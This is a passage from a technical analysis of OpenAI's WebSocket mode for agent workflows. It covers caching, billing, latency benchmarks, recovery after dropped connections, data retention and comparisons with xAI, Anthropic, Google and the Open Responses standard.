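OpenAI also stores each response for 30 days by default, which provides a longer-lasting record of the conversation. Developers can view stored responses in their account or retrieve them through the API. They can turn storage off with `store: false`, with or without WebSocket mode. If a program refers to a response that is no longer in the connection-local cache, the server may be able to load the stored copy, though more slowly. If storage is off, the server returns an error and the program has to send the full conversation again.

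OpenAI has a separate Conversations API for conversations that need to last longer than 30 days. It gives the whole conversation a permanent ID, so a program can return to it from another device or in a later job.

The connection-local cache can also be confused with prompt caching because of its name. It lets the server avoid converting old text to tokens again, whereas prompt caching reduces the work done inside the model. To process a conversation, a model calculates intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to refer back to earlier text. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company's servers can save these states and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, so the model doesn't have to process those tokens again.

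Before WebSocket mode, Codex already avoided much repeated computation through prompt caching, which reuses the model's earlier calculations. Bolin writes that the Codex team focused on this because running the model usually takes more resources than sending data. When caching succeeds, the model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square, even if the program keeps resending the whole conversation.

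Small changes can prevent the match. Codex once listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the server couldn't reuse the saved states even though the tools were the same. In OpenAI's failing-test example, the second message tells the model not to call any more tools but still includes the tool's definition. Deleting the definition would change the start of the prompt, and the model would have to process everything after it again.

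OpenAI doesn't guarantee a match even when the text is identical. Saved states expire, and they are kept on individual machines, so a request may go to a different machine when traffic is heavy. For GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can prepare the prompt cache in advance with the `prewarm` setting. This is similar in purpose to `generate: false`, but separate from it: `generate: false` prepares the state of a request in WebSocket mode.

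| | Connection-local cache | Stored response | Prompt cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Recent conversation state, including tokens | A record of the response | The model's key-value states |
| How the server finds it | Response ID | Response ID | Identical start of the prompt |
| How long it lasts | At most until the connection closes | 30 days by default | At least 30 minutes by default on GPT-5.6 and later |
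| Available over HTTP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowers the price of input | No | No | Yes |

### What OpenAI charges for

WebSocket mode reduces the amount of text a program sends, but it doesn't appear to reduce the number of tokens OpenAI bills. OpenAI's documentation states that when a program uses previous_response_id, all earlier input in the chain still counts as input. It also says the field works the same way in WebSocket mode as over HTTP, and mentions no billing exception. In the 30-request job, a developer would therefore pay for 735,000 input tokens either way.

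How much those tokens cost depends mainly on prompt caching. On GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026, input costs $2 per million tokens. Saving tokens in the prompt cache costs $2.50 per million, and reusing them costs $0.10 per million. Without caching, the input for the whole job would cost $1.47. If every request found a match in the cache, the developer would pay about 17 cents in total to save 39,000 tokens and reuse the other 696,000.

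On GPT-6.2 models, prompt caching doesn't cover the instructions field, which OpenAI's servers place after the rest of the input. OpenAI charges the full price for these instructions in every request. Repeating 2,000 tokens of instructions in 30 requests would cost the full rate for 60,000 tokens. If the developer put the same instructions in a message at the start of the conversation, and every later request matched the cache, they would cost the same as 5,400 tokens at the full rate.

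## How much faster agents run

The main reason to adopt WebSocket mode is speed, since it doesn't appear to lower the token bill. In its guide, OpenAI promises "up to roughly 40% faster end-to-end execution" for runs with 20 or more tool calls. That figure covers the whole job, including the time the developer's tools take to run.

That figure is the top of OpenAI's range, which The Decoder reported at launch as 20 to 40%. Neither source gives an average. The threshold is in tool calls, not requests. A model can call several tools in one response, so a run with 20 tool calls may have far fewer than 20 requests for the open connection to speed up.

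OpenAI's "40% faster" could mean 40% less time, which would cut a 100-second job to 60 seconds, or 1.4 times the speed, which would cut it to about 71. OpenAI doesn't specify which it means, and the answer determines whether an outside test supports the figure. When Anirudh Mendiratta compared the two kinds of connection for InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents*, the average time per task fell from 40.8 seconds to 28.9. That is 29% less time, well short of 40%, but it is 1.41 times the speed, which matches OpenAI's figure almost exactly.

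Yu and Nathan credit the 40% speedup to several changes, of which the WebSocket was the most important. The earlier changes sped up individual requests, so programs that still use HTTP presumably benefit from them too. A developer who switches now would therefore gain only the part of the speedup that comes from the open connection.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the WebSocket may account for only a small part of the reduction in the wait before the first token. Yu and Nathan say the earlier work cut that wait by close to 45%. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI reported a 50% cut with the WebSocket included. If both figures start from the same baseline, a one-second wait fell to 0.55 seconds before the WebSocket and 0.50 seconds with it, a further cut of about 9%. OpenAI doesn't give either baseline.

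Other companies have used the 40% figure for a different measurement. On launch day, AI SDK (2026), the team behind a programming library from the cloud company Vercel, advertised up to 40% less "time to first byte", the wait until a reply begins. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* repeats this as a 40% reduction in latency, alongside gains of 39% for the coding agent Cline and up to 30% for the code editor Cursor. But if a reply takes one second to begin and the whole step takes five, cutting that wait by 40% shortens the step by only 8%.

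### When overhead matters

WebSocket mode can reduce only overhead, the time in each step when neither the model nor the tool is running. Overhead includes sending the request, checking it and converting text to tokens.

The example below uses assumed numbers to show what changes when the model is fast. In each step, the model writes 300 tokens, the tool runs for one second, and overhead takes half a second.

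| | 65 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model writes 300 tokens | 4.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Tool runs | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Overhead | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Whole step | 6.1 s | 1.8 s |
| Step without overhead | 5.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Time saved | 8% | 28% |

Removing the overhead saves 15 seconds over 30 steps with either model. This cuts the slower model's job from 183 seconds to 168, which a user might not notice, and the faster model's job from 54 seconds to 39.

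In general, the share of time saved is o / (o + N/s + t), where o is the overhead per step, N is the number of output tokens, s is the model's speed and t is the time the tool takes. Even with an infinitely fast model, the saving would be only 33% in this example, because the tool still takes one second. If the tool is a test suite that runs for 30 seconds, the saving with the fast model drops below 2%.

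Removing overhead saves a larger share of the time when steps are short. If the slower model writes only 50 tokens to open a file, and the file opens in a tenth of a second, removing half a second of overhead would shorten the step by 37%. An agent that mostly reads files could come close to OpenAI's figure on an ordinary model, but one that writes long passages of code or waits for tests would not.

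The example assumes that all the overhead is removed, but in February OpenAI reported an 80% reduction in overhead per round trip (one request and its response). In the example, that reduction would save 7% of the time with the slower model and 22% with the faster one. OpenAI gave only a percentage, so developers can't tell from it how many seconds they would save on a job.

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the model that prompted OpenAI's work, runs on special chips from Cerebras. According to Yu and Nathan, it reached its target of 1,000 tokens a second, with bursts of up to 4,000. (InfoQ gives these figures as transactions per second, which would mean a thousand separate requests every second.) In the example, Spark is 15 times as fast as GPT-5.2, but this makes each step only 3.4 times as fast if the overhead remains, and 4.3 times as fast if it is removed.

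That speed comes with lower accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests coding and other command-line work, Spark scored 58.4% and the larger GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, The Decoder reported. A developer who has to repeat or repair a failed job may lose more time than the faster steps saved.

### How the data adds up

The example uses the same overhead for every step, but a program that resends the whole conversation has more to send each time. Mendiratta noticed this while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over a plane's internet connection. By the third or fourth turn, requests were timing out.

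The data adds up the same way as the input tokens OpenAI bills for a phone call. If the first request contains a kilobytes and each step adds b more, n requests contain a total of na + b·n(n − 1)/2 kilobytes. For long runs, this total grows roughly with the square of n.

In InfoQ's benchmark with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI text model, requests over HTTP grew from 2 KB to 38 KB over ten turns, about 4 KB a turn. Steady growth at that rate gives a total of 200 KB, reasonably close to the measured average of 176 KB per task. A task of 20 turns would then send 800 KB and one of 40 turns 3.2 MB, so doubling the number of turns quadruples the data sent.

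Over the WebSocket, each message stayed between 2 and 4 KB, and the average total was 32 KB, 82% less than over HTTP. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, the reduction was 86%. The reduction depends on the length of the run. At the same rates of growth, it would be about 96% at 40 turns.

All of this data uploads quickly on a normal connection. The 144 KB saved per GPT-5.4 task would take about a tenth of a second at 10 megabits per second. On a plane, saving that upload could make an otherwise useless agent work.

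The reduction matters more to OpenAI, which receives data from all users at once. Mendiratta estimates that with a million coding sessions running at the same time, WebSocket mode would cut incoming traffic by 29 gigabits a second. The million is a guess based on published user numbers.

### What Cline and InfoQ measured

The makers of Cline compared WebSocket mode with their usual HTTP connection, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex. According to Mendiratta, they found WebSocket mode about 15% faster on simple tasks, 39% faster on complex ones involving many files, and up to 50% faster in the best cases. Opening the WebSocket slightly delayed the first turn. The figures appear without times in seconds or the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

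Mendiratta attributes the pattern to savings building up over many turns. That explains why longer jobs save more seconds, but not why they save a larger percentage. If every step takes six seconds and saves half a second, a job saves about 8% whether it has five steps or 50. For complex jobs to save a larger share, the overhead on each step has to grow as the conversation gets longer, or the steps have to be shorter. OpenAI says the overhead did grow, because its servers used to process the full history for each request.

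Mendiratta's own benchmark has three coding tasks: fixing a failing test, adding a search feature, and reorganising the part of a program that communicates with a server. The tools are simulated and return prepared file contents and test results, but a real model decides which tools to call and when to stop. Mendiratta ran each configuration three times. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows.

| Average | HTTP | WebSocket | Change |
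|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time per task | 40.8 s | 28.9 s | −29% |
| Wait for first token, all turns | 1.253 s | 1.111 s | −11% |
| Wait for first token, first turn | 1.255 s | 1.075 s | −14% |
| Data sent per task | 176 KB | 32 KB | −82% |
| Data received per task | 485 KB | 343 KB | −29% |

With GPT-4o-mini, tasks took 15% less time. Tasks averaged 8 to 11 turns and 9 to 16 tool calls across both models and both types of connection. Most runs were therefore shorter than those OpenAI's claim covers, so a saving of less than 40% wouldn't contradict it.

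### Where the 12 seconds went

With the WebSocket, GPT-5.4 finished each task 11.9 seconds faster on average. According to Mendiratta, this is because the program uploads less and the server probably has less to reprocess. Uploading and reprocessing both happen before the model produces its first token, so any time saved on them should shorten the wait for that token.

That wait fell by only 0.142 seconds per turn, or 1.1 to 1.6 seconds over 8 to 11 turns, which leaves more than ten seconds unexplained.

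The WebSocket runs took 29% less time than the HTTP runs and also received 29% less data, so both took 84 milliseconds per kilobyte received. This data is mainly the model's output, and there is no obvious reason why a WebSocket would make the model write less. The WebSocket runs may simply have been shorter because the model happened to take fewer turns or write less in each.

This could easily happen with so few runs. The same model may read four files before fixing a bug on one attempt and two on the next, and Mendiratta gives a range of 5 to 15 turns for the search feature alone. The article doesn't give the average number of turns for each connection separately. If GPT-5.4 averaged 11 turns over HTTP and 8 over the WebSocket, that 27% reduction would be enough to account for nearly all of the time saved.

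The WebSocket may still account for part of the gap, despite the matching 29% figures. HTTP streaming adds a line naming the event type to every small piece of output, so the same answer takes somewhat more data than over a WebSocket. In February, OpenAI also reported 30% less overhead per token, which would shorten the time after the first token. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole gap.

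The waits don't fit the reprocessing explanation well either. If a longer history slowed the server down, later turns over HTTP should have taken longer to start than the first, but the average wait was 1.253 seconds across all turns and 1.255 seconds on the first. The WebSocket's advantage was largest on the first turn, when there was no history to leave out. Mendiratta regards the first-turn difference as noise, but it is larger than the average difference across all turns.

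Mendiratta's benchmark is too small to rule out a larger effect in real projects. A request of 38 KB holds roughly 10,000 tokens, while an agent working on a large program may have read many times that. Cline's 39% on complex tasks could come from such long conversations.

The amount of history also doesn't easily explain the gap between the two models. Mendiratta suggests that GPT-5.4 gained more because its longer responses add more context at each turn. But over HTTP, runs with GPT-5.4 sent only 15% more data than runs with GPT-4o-mini (176 KB against 153 KB), while the percentage of time saved was almost twice as large.

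The HTTP runs in this benchmark sent the full conversation again with every request. HTTP can also continue from a stored response, which Mendiratta expects to be faster than resending everything but slower than the WebSocket. The benchmark doesn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from keeping the connection open and how much from sending less. A better comparison would replay the same recorded tool calls over all three setups, so that each had the same number of steps.

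### The same number of requests each way

openai-oxide's *Benchmarks* gives results from smaller tests of an unofficial library that connects programs written in Rust to OpenAI. Each test makes a fixed number of requests to GPT-5.4, which avoids the problem of runs that differ in length. The times are medians from three runs of five repetitions each.

| Requests | HTTP | WebSocket | Less time | Saved per request |
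|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.01 s | 0.71 s | 30% | 0.30 s |
| 2 | 2.36 s | 1.43 s | 40% | 0.47 s |
| 5 | 5.81 s | 3.23 s | 44% | 0.52 s |

These savings are close to the half-second assumed in the earlier example, and they are good evidence that the WebSocket can save a meaningful amount of time. The percentages are high because each request took only about a second over HTTP, with no slow tool to wait for. Saving the same half-second on a six-second step would cut its time by only 8%.

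The saving also depends on the HTTP program used for comparison. openai-oxide's page lists times for another Rust library, genai, which made one request in 0.84 seconds and two in 1.64 without a WebSocket. Against those times, openai-oxide's WebSocket saves 15% and 13%, rather than 30% and 40%. The page describes the prompts as identical, but the libraries may differ in how they prepare requests or read replies. A developer who already has an efficient HTTP program may therefore gain less from a WebSocket than the larger figures suggest.

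Little of the saving comes from avoiding a new connection for each request. openai-oxide's HTTP tests already reused open connections. ComputeSDK's *OpenAI (Direct)* reports a median of 881 milliseconds for a request to OpenAI on a new connection, including about 8 milliseconds to find the server, connect and set up encryption. According to ComputeSDK's *AI Gateway Benchmarks*, the results depend on the network the requests come from. The test machine was evidently very close to OpenAI's servers, and a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi would take longer to connect.

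The saving therefore most likely comes from less work on OpenAI's servers. Over a WebSocket, the server can take some shortcuts that don't require a long history, such as reusing its choice of model, which would explain why openai-oxide found a gain even with a single request. But nobody outside OpenAI has measured each shortcut's effect separately.

### Measurements on newer models

OpenAI's 40% figure is now old. OpenAI's guide has the same sentence about it in the June 2026 and late November versions, although the November examples use GPT-6.2 Astra. When Vercel added WebSocket mode to AI Gateway, its service for passing requests to different companies' models, *WebSocket support for OpenAI Responses API live on AI Gateway* (Dawkins and Zheng, 2026) cited OpenAI's figure and gave no measurement of its own.

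Nanocodex, a library for building coding agents that uses only WebSocket mode, has measurements from July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, three requests that continued a conversation from an earlier point sent a total of 2,175 bytes, 97.4% less than the 84,612 bytes needed to resend the history. According to Nanocodex's documentation, the API still evaluates the whole conversation and counts all of its tokens, so the reduction in data doesn't imply a similar reduction in the model's work.

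Nanocodex also completed ten short turns in 14.8 seconds, compared with 25.0 for OpenAI's Codex. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connection, because Nanocodex ran with a minimal prompt and none of its usual tools, while Codex ran as a complete product. Most of the gap arose in the first two turns. From the third turn on, the typical difference was 0.23 seconds a turn, so the last eight turns account for only about two seconds of the ten-second gap.

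In another Nanocodex result, covering 41 coding tasks, the model and the programs it ran accounted for 99.9% of the time. Nanocodex's own code on the developer's computer took the other 0.1%. Delays on OpenAI's servers would count toward the model's share, so the 0.1% may not include all the overhead, and the result doesn't show how much time a faster connection could save.

Developers can also save time by making fewer requests. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and combines their results. For instance, to find certain transactions in 100 company filings, the model can write code that fetches and filters the filings, without reading each result before asking for the next.

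If one such program runs ten independent lookups, the agent needs one round trip instead of ten. In the example with half a second of overhead per step, this saves 4.5 seconds on any kind of connection, plus the time the model would have spent writing nine more responses. Rogo, which makes AI tools for finance, told OpenAI that in its tests the method used 21% fewer input tokens with no loss of quality, but it gave no figure for time. An agent that already works this way has fewer round trips left for WebSocket mode to shorten.

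## What it costs to depend on an open connection

In WebSocket mode, the server's memory of a conversation lasts only as long as the connection. OpenAI closes every connection after at most 60 minutes, with the error `websocket_connection_limit_reached`. A connection can also end sooner if a laptop loses Wi-Fi or the provider updates its servers, which xAI warns can happen with its own similar service.

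Short jobs rarely reach the time limit. The 30-step example with the slower model took about three minutes. But an agent that works for eight hours has to reconnect at least seven times, so its developer needs to plan for it.

### A connection that drops at step 15

Suppose again that a job takes 30 requests, the first is 10,000 tokens long, and each step adds 1,000. The model's 15th response includes a call for the program to run some tests, and the connection drops while they are running.

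If OpenAI has stored the responses, as it does by default, the program opens a new WebSocket and sends the test results with the ID of the 15th response. The server loads the stored conversation, and the model continues with step 16. That step starts more slowly than usual, but afterwards the new connection has its own cache.

If the developer has turned storage off, the same message produces the error `previous_response_not_found`. The program then has to start a new chain of responses by leaving out the ID and sending the whole conversation, about 25,000 tokens. It can do this only if it has kept a copy of the task, the model's output (including its encrypted reasoning) and every tool result.

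With one such resend, the program would send at most 63,000 tokens over the whole job, compared with 735,000 if it sent the full history with each request. In InfoQ, Mendiratta suggests restarting the task if the connection drops with storage off. That would waste 15 steps, and if the agent had already edited files, the second attempt would start from different code than the first.

A connection that drops while the model is still generating a response causes more trouble. The program has no complete 15th response to continue from, so it has to go back to the 14th, and the model may generate a different tool call this time. If the program runs tool calls before the response finishes, it could send the same email twice.

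When a user adds instructions while the model is working, OpenAI keeps them in a queue that exists only on the current connection, so storage doesn't protect them if the connection drops. OpenAI advises developers to record what they send and compare it with the conversation before sending it again.

### Why an error also clears the cache

When a request fails, the server clears the cached response that the request was meant to continue, so a program can lose the cached conversation even while the connection stays open. xAI, whose service has the same rule, says the rule is there to keep a retry from continuing from a broken state.

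The state could break because the server adds new tokens to those already in the cache. A request that fails halfway might leave only part of a tool result in the cache, and a retry could then add the whole result after it. OpenAI doesn't describe such a case, but clearing the cache would prevent it.

If responses are stored, the server can load a clean copy after an error, but with storage off the program has to resend everything, even if the error was a misspelled setting in its own request. The rule covers all errors with codes in the 400s, which usually mean a problem with the request, and the 500s, which mean a problem on the server. These include 429, which OpenAI uses for traffic that grows too quickly, and 503, which it uses for overloaded models. If the rule applies to these as written, programs with storage off have to send their longest requests when the servers are busiest.

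### Zero Data Retention

Some customers have to turn storage off. Under Zero Data Retention, which requires OpenAI's approval, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses.

Setting `store: false` stops OpenAI from storing responses as application state, but not from keeping abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses and which it normally keeps for up to 30 days. Zero Data Retention also keeps the customer's content out of these logs, and it makes the server treat `store` as false even when a request sets it to true.

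In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it does not retain prompts or responses "after a request is processed". Read literally, this seems to conflict with WebSocket mode, in which the server holds the latest response between requests for up to an hour. OpenAI treats the two as compatible because the server keeps the response only in memory, never on disk, and loses it when the connection closes.

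Even under this arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it is legally required to report. Prompt caching may also leave encrypted key-value states for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

A customer with this privacy can't recover conversations from a copy stored by OpenAI, and can't turn storage on for a single important job. The Conversations API doesn't qualify for Zero Data Retention, and neither does the Agents API, which OpenAI released in public beta on 10 September 2026 and which handles recovery for the developer. A hospital that doesn't want OpenAI to keep patient records would therefore have to store its agents' conversations securely itself, or lose them whenever a connection dropped.

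Zero Data Retention also limits what OpenAI can check for misuse, because its existing safety systems for these customers review each interaction separately. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for patterns across related interactions. Customers with Zero Data Retention who adopt it have to set up storage that they control, and the content stays there.

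### From one response at a time to sixteen

At launch, a connection could run only one response at a time. If a program sent several requests, the server queued them. OpenAI told developers to open more connections to run requests in parallel. By late November 2026, OpenAI had relaxed most of the limits.

| On one connection | First half of 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses running at once | 1 | 16 |
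| Named streams | None | 32 |
| Forking a conversation onto another stream | No | Yes |
| New instructions during a response | No | Yes, with GPT-6 models |
| Maximum duration | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

A stream is a separate queue of requests within a connection. In OpenAI's example, a stream called "planner" drafts a plan for deploying software, and another called "research" lists the risks at the same time. Pieces of both answers arrive mixed together, and the program sorts them by stream name.

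The server still uses the response ID, not the stream name, to identify which conversation to continue, so a program that sends a second request to the "planner" stream without an ID starts a new conversation.

A program can use the two separately to fork a conversation. In OpenAI's example, the program sends the ID of the planner's response to a new stream called "critic" and asks for gaps in the plan. Meanwhile, the planner continues from the same response and adds steps for undoing a failed update. Both streams have the original plan as context, but neither receives what the other writes next.

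When storage is off, forks must be timed carefully because the cache keeps only the latest response in each stream. If the planner moves on before the critic has started, the original plan may disappear from the cache, and the critic's request then fails with `previous_response_not_found`. The program avoids this by waiting for the server to report that the critic's response is in progress before it lets the planner move on. If the fork fails, the server keeps the shared response, contrary to its usual rule, so the planner can continue.

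A 17th response waits until one of the 16 has finished, but a 33rd stream name causes an error. The limit on names includes those no longer in use, so a program that creates a new name for every small task will eventually run out. It can reuse an old name or open another connection.

When a connection shared by many conversations closes, every stream loses its cache, and the program has to recover each conversation separately. With storage off and 25,000 tokens in each of 32 streams, it would have to resend 800,000 tokens, or roughly 3.2 MB of English text. Developers can limit the loss by spreading important jobs over several connections.

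### Whether other suppliers offer the same thing

In a spring 2026 InfoQ article, Mendiratta described WebSocket mode as specific to OpenAI and warned that adopting it would tie developers to one supplier. At the time, Anthropic, Google and the common programs for running models locally had no equivalent for text agents, though Google used WebSockets for live audio and video.

That is no longer true of every supplier, because xAI now documents an almost identical mode, with the same messages, error codes and example of looking for a function called fizz_buzz. A connection lasts up to 25 minutes and runs one response at a time. xAI reports up to about 20% lower latency than with HTTP requests that also continued from a response ID, a comparison that Mendiratta's benchmark lacked. This suggests that the open connection helps even when the program no longer resends the history, though the figure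 is a maximum from xAI's own tests.

A developer could probably move a simple program from OpenAI to xAI by changing the address, the key and the model's name. A program that uses several streams, forks or steering would need more changes. The developer also couldn't switch companies partway through a job by passing on a response ID, because the second company wouldn't have the conversation.

Vercel's AI Gateway has supported OpenAI's WebSocket mode since 27 July 2026, when Dawkins and Zheng announced it. The gateway offers many companies' models, but using it in this mode doesn't remove the dependence on OpenAI. According to Vercel's *OpenAI Responses API WebSocket Mode with AI Gateway*, the mode works only with OpenAI's text models from GPT-5.4 onward. If a program requests an Anthropic model, the gateway returns an error and closes the connection. It also closes the connection if the program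 switches from one OpenAI model to another.

Connections through the gateway last about 13 minutes, so an hour-long job has to reconnect at least four times. With storage off, it must send the full conversation each time.

Anthropic and Google, by contrast, keep the conversation on the server without tying it to an open connection. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list message threads, a feature in beta since 2 November 2026 that lets each later request contain only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a brief loss of Wi-Fi shouldn't matter, but a six-minute test suite between requests would outlast the thread.

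Google's *Interactions API*, generally available since June 2026, lets a program continue from the ID of an earlier exchange. Google stores these exchanges for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. If a developer turns storage off, the program can't continue from an ID and has to resend the history.

| Service | Type of connection | How long a program can avoid resending |
|---|---|---|
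| OpenAI, storage off | WebSocket | Up to 60 minutes |
| xAI, storage off | WebSocket | Up to 25 minutes |
| OpenAI through Vercel, storage off | WebSocket | About 13 minutes |
| Anthropic, message threads | HTTP | Until five minutes after the last request |
| Google, storage on | HTTP | 55 days (paid) or one day (free) |

Avoiding repeated uploads is therefore no longer a reason to choose OpenAI. WebSocket mode still has an advantage for customers who also want nothing stored, for whom xAI is the closest alternative. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its newest top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception.

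### A shared standard

A common standard would make it easier to change suppliers. OpenAI announced one, Open Responses, on 15 January 2026. It is an open-source specification, based on the Responses API, for programs that work with models from different companies. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) called it the standardisation effort he had most wanted for language models. The launch partners included OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available ones.

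Open Responses added WebSocket support on 24 April 2026, two months after OpenAI launched its own mode. Open Responses' *Specification* makes this support optional, so a supplier can follow the standard while offering only HTTP. For suppliers that offer WebSockets, the standard's rules on continuing, clearing the cache and recovering are the same as OpenAI's.

The April 2026 version of the specification also prohibits running several responses at once on one connection, which OpenAI's service now allows. Programs written to the specification should still work with OpenAI, because requests without a stream name run one after another as before. But an agent built around 16 parallel responses relies on an OpenAI feature that goes beyond that version of the specification.

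The specification limits connections to 60 minutes, while xAI limits them to 25. A program that reconnects when it receives the connection-limit error, rather than after a fixed time, will work with both.

### When HTTP is the better choice

A program that sends one request and gets one response has no earlier conversation for the server to keep. In openai-oxide's tests, a WebSocket saved a few tenths of a second on single requests, which may not justify writing the code to reconnect and recover.

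Serverless programs usually can't use WebSocket mode. They run on a cloud company's machines only while handling a request, so they can't hold a connection open between steps. They can still continue from a stored response over HTTP, which avoids resending the history, but they don't get the faster start from memory.

HTTP also suits developers who switch between suppliers during a job, for example by using one company's model to plan and another's to write code. Every major supplier accepts HTTP requests. Because the program has to send each new model the earlier conversation, WebSocket mode would save much less.

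Errors are also easier to investigate when an HTTP request contains the full conversation. The request is a complete record of what the program sent, and a developer can send it again the next day. A WebSocket message may contain only a tool result and a response ID. With storage off, that ID stops working when the connection closes, so the developer would have to reconstruct the conversation before repeating the request.

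For jobs that should continue after the user closes their laptop, HTTP has a background setting that WebSocket mode lacks. The Agents API is another option that manages the session and recovery, but it makes developers more dependent on OpenAI because the company also runs the agent loop.

A program can also use both kinds of connection. Developer notes published by doc.haus describe one that sends its main requests over a WebSocket but uses HTTP for small jobs such as giving a conversation a title. It replaces each WebSocket after 55 minutes, before it reaches OpenAI's time limit. If the connection fails, the program retries up to five times, then continues the session over HTTP.
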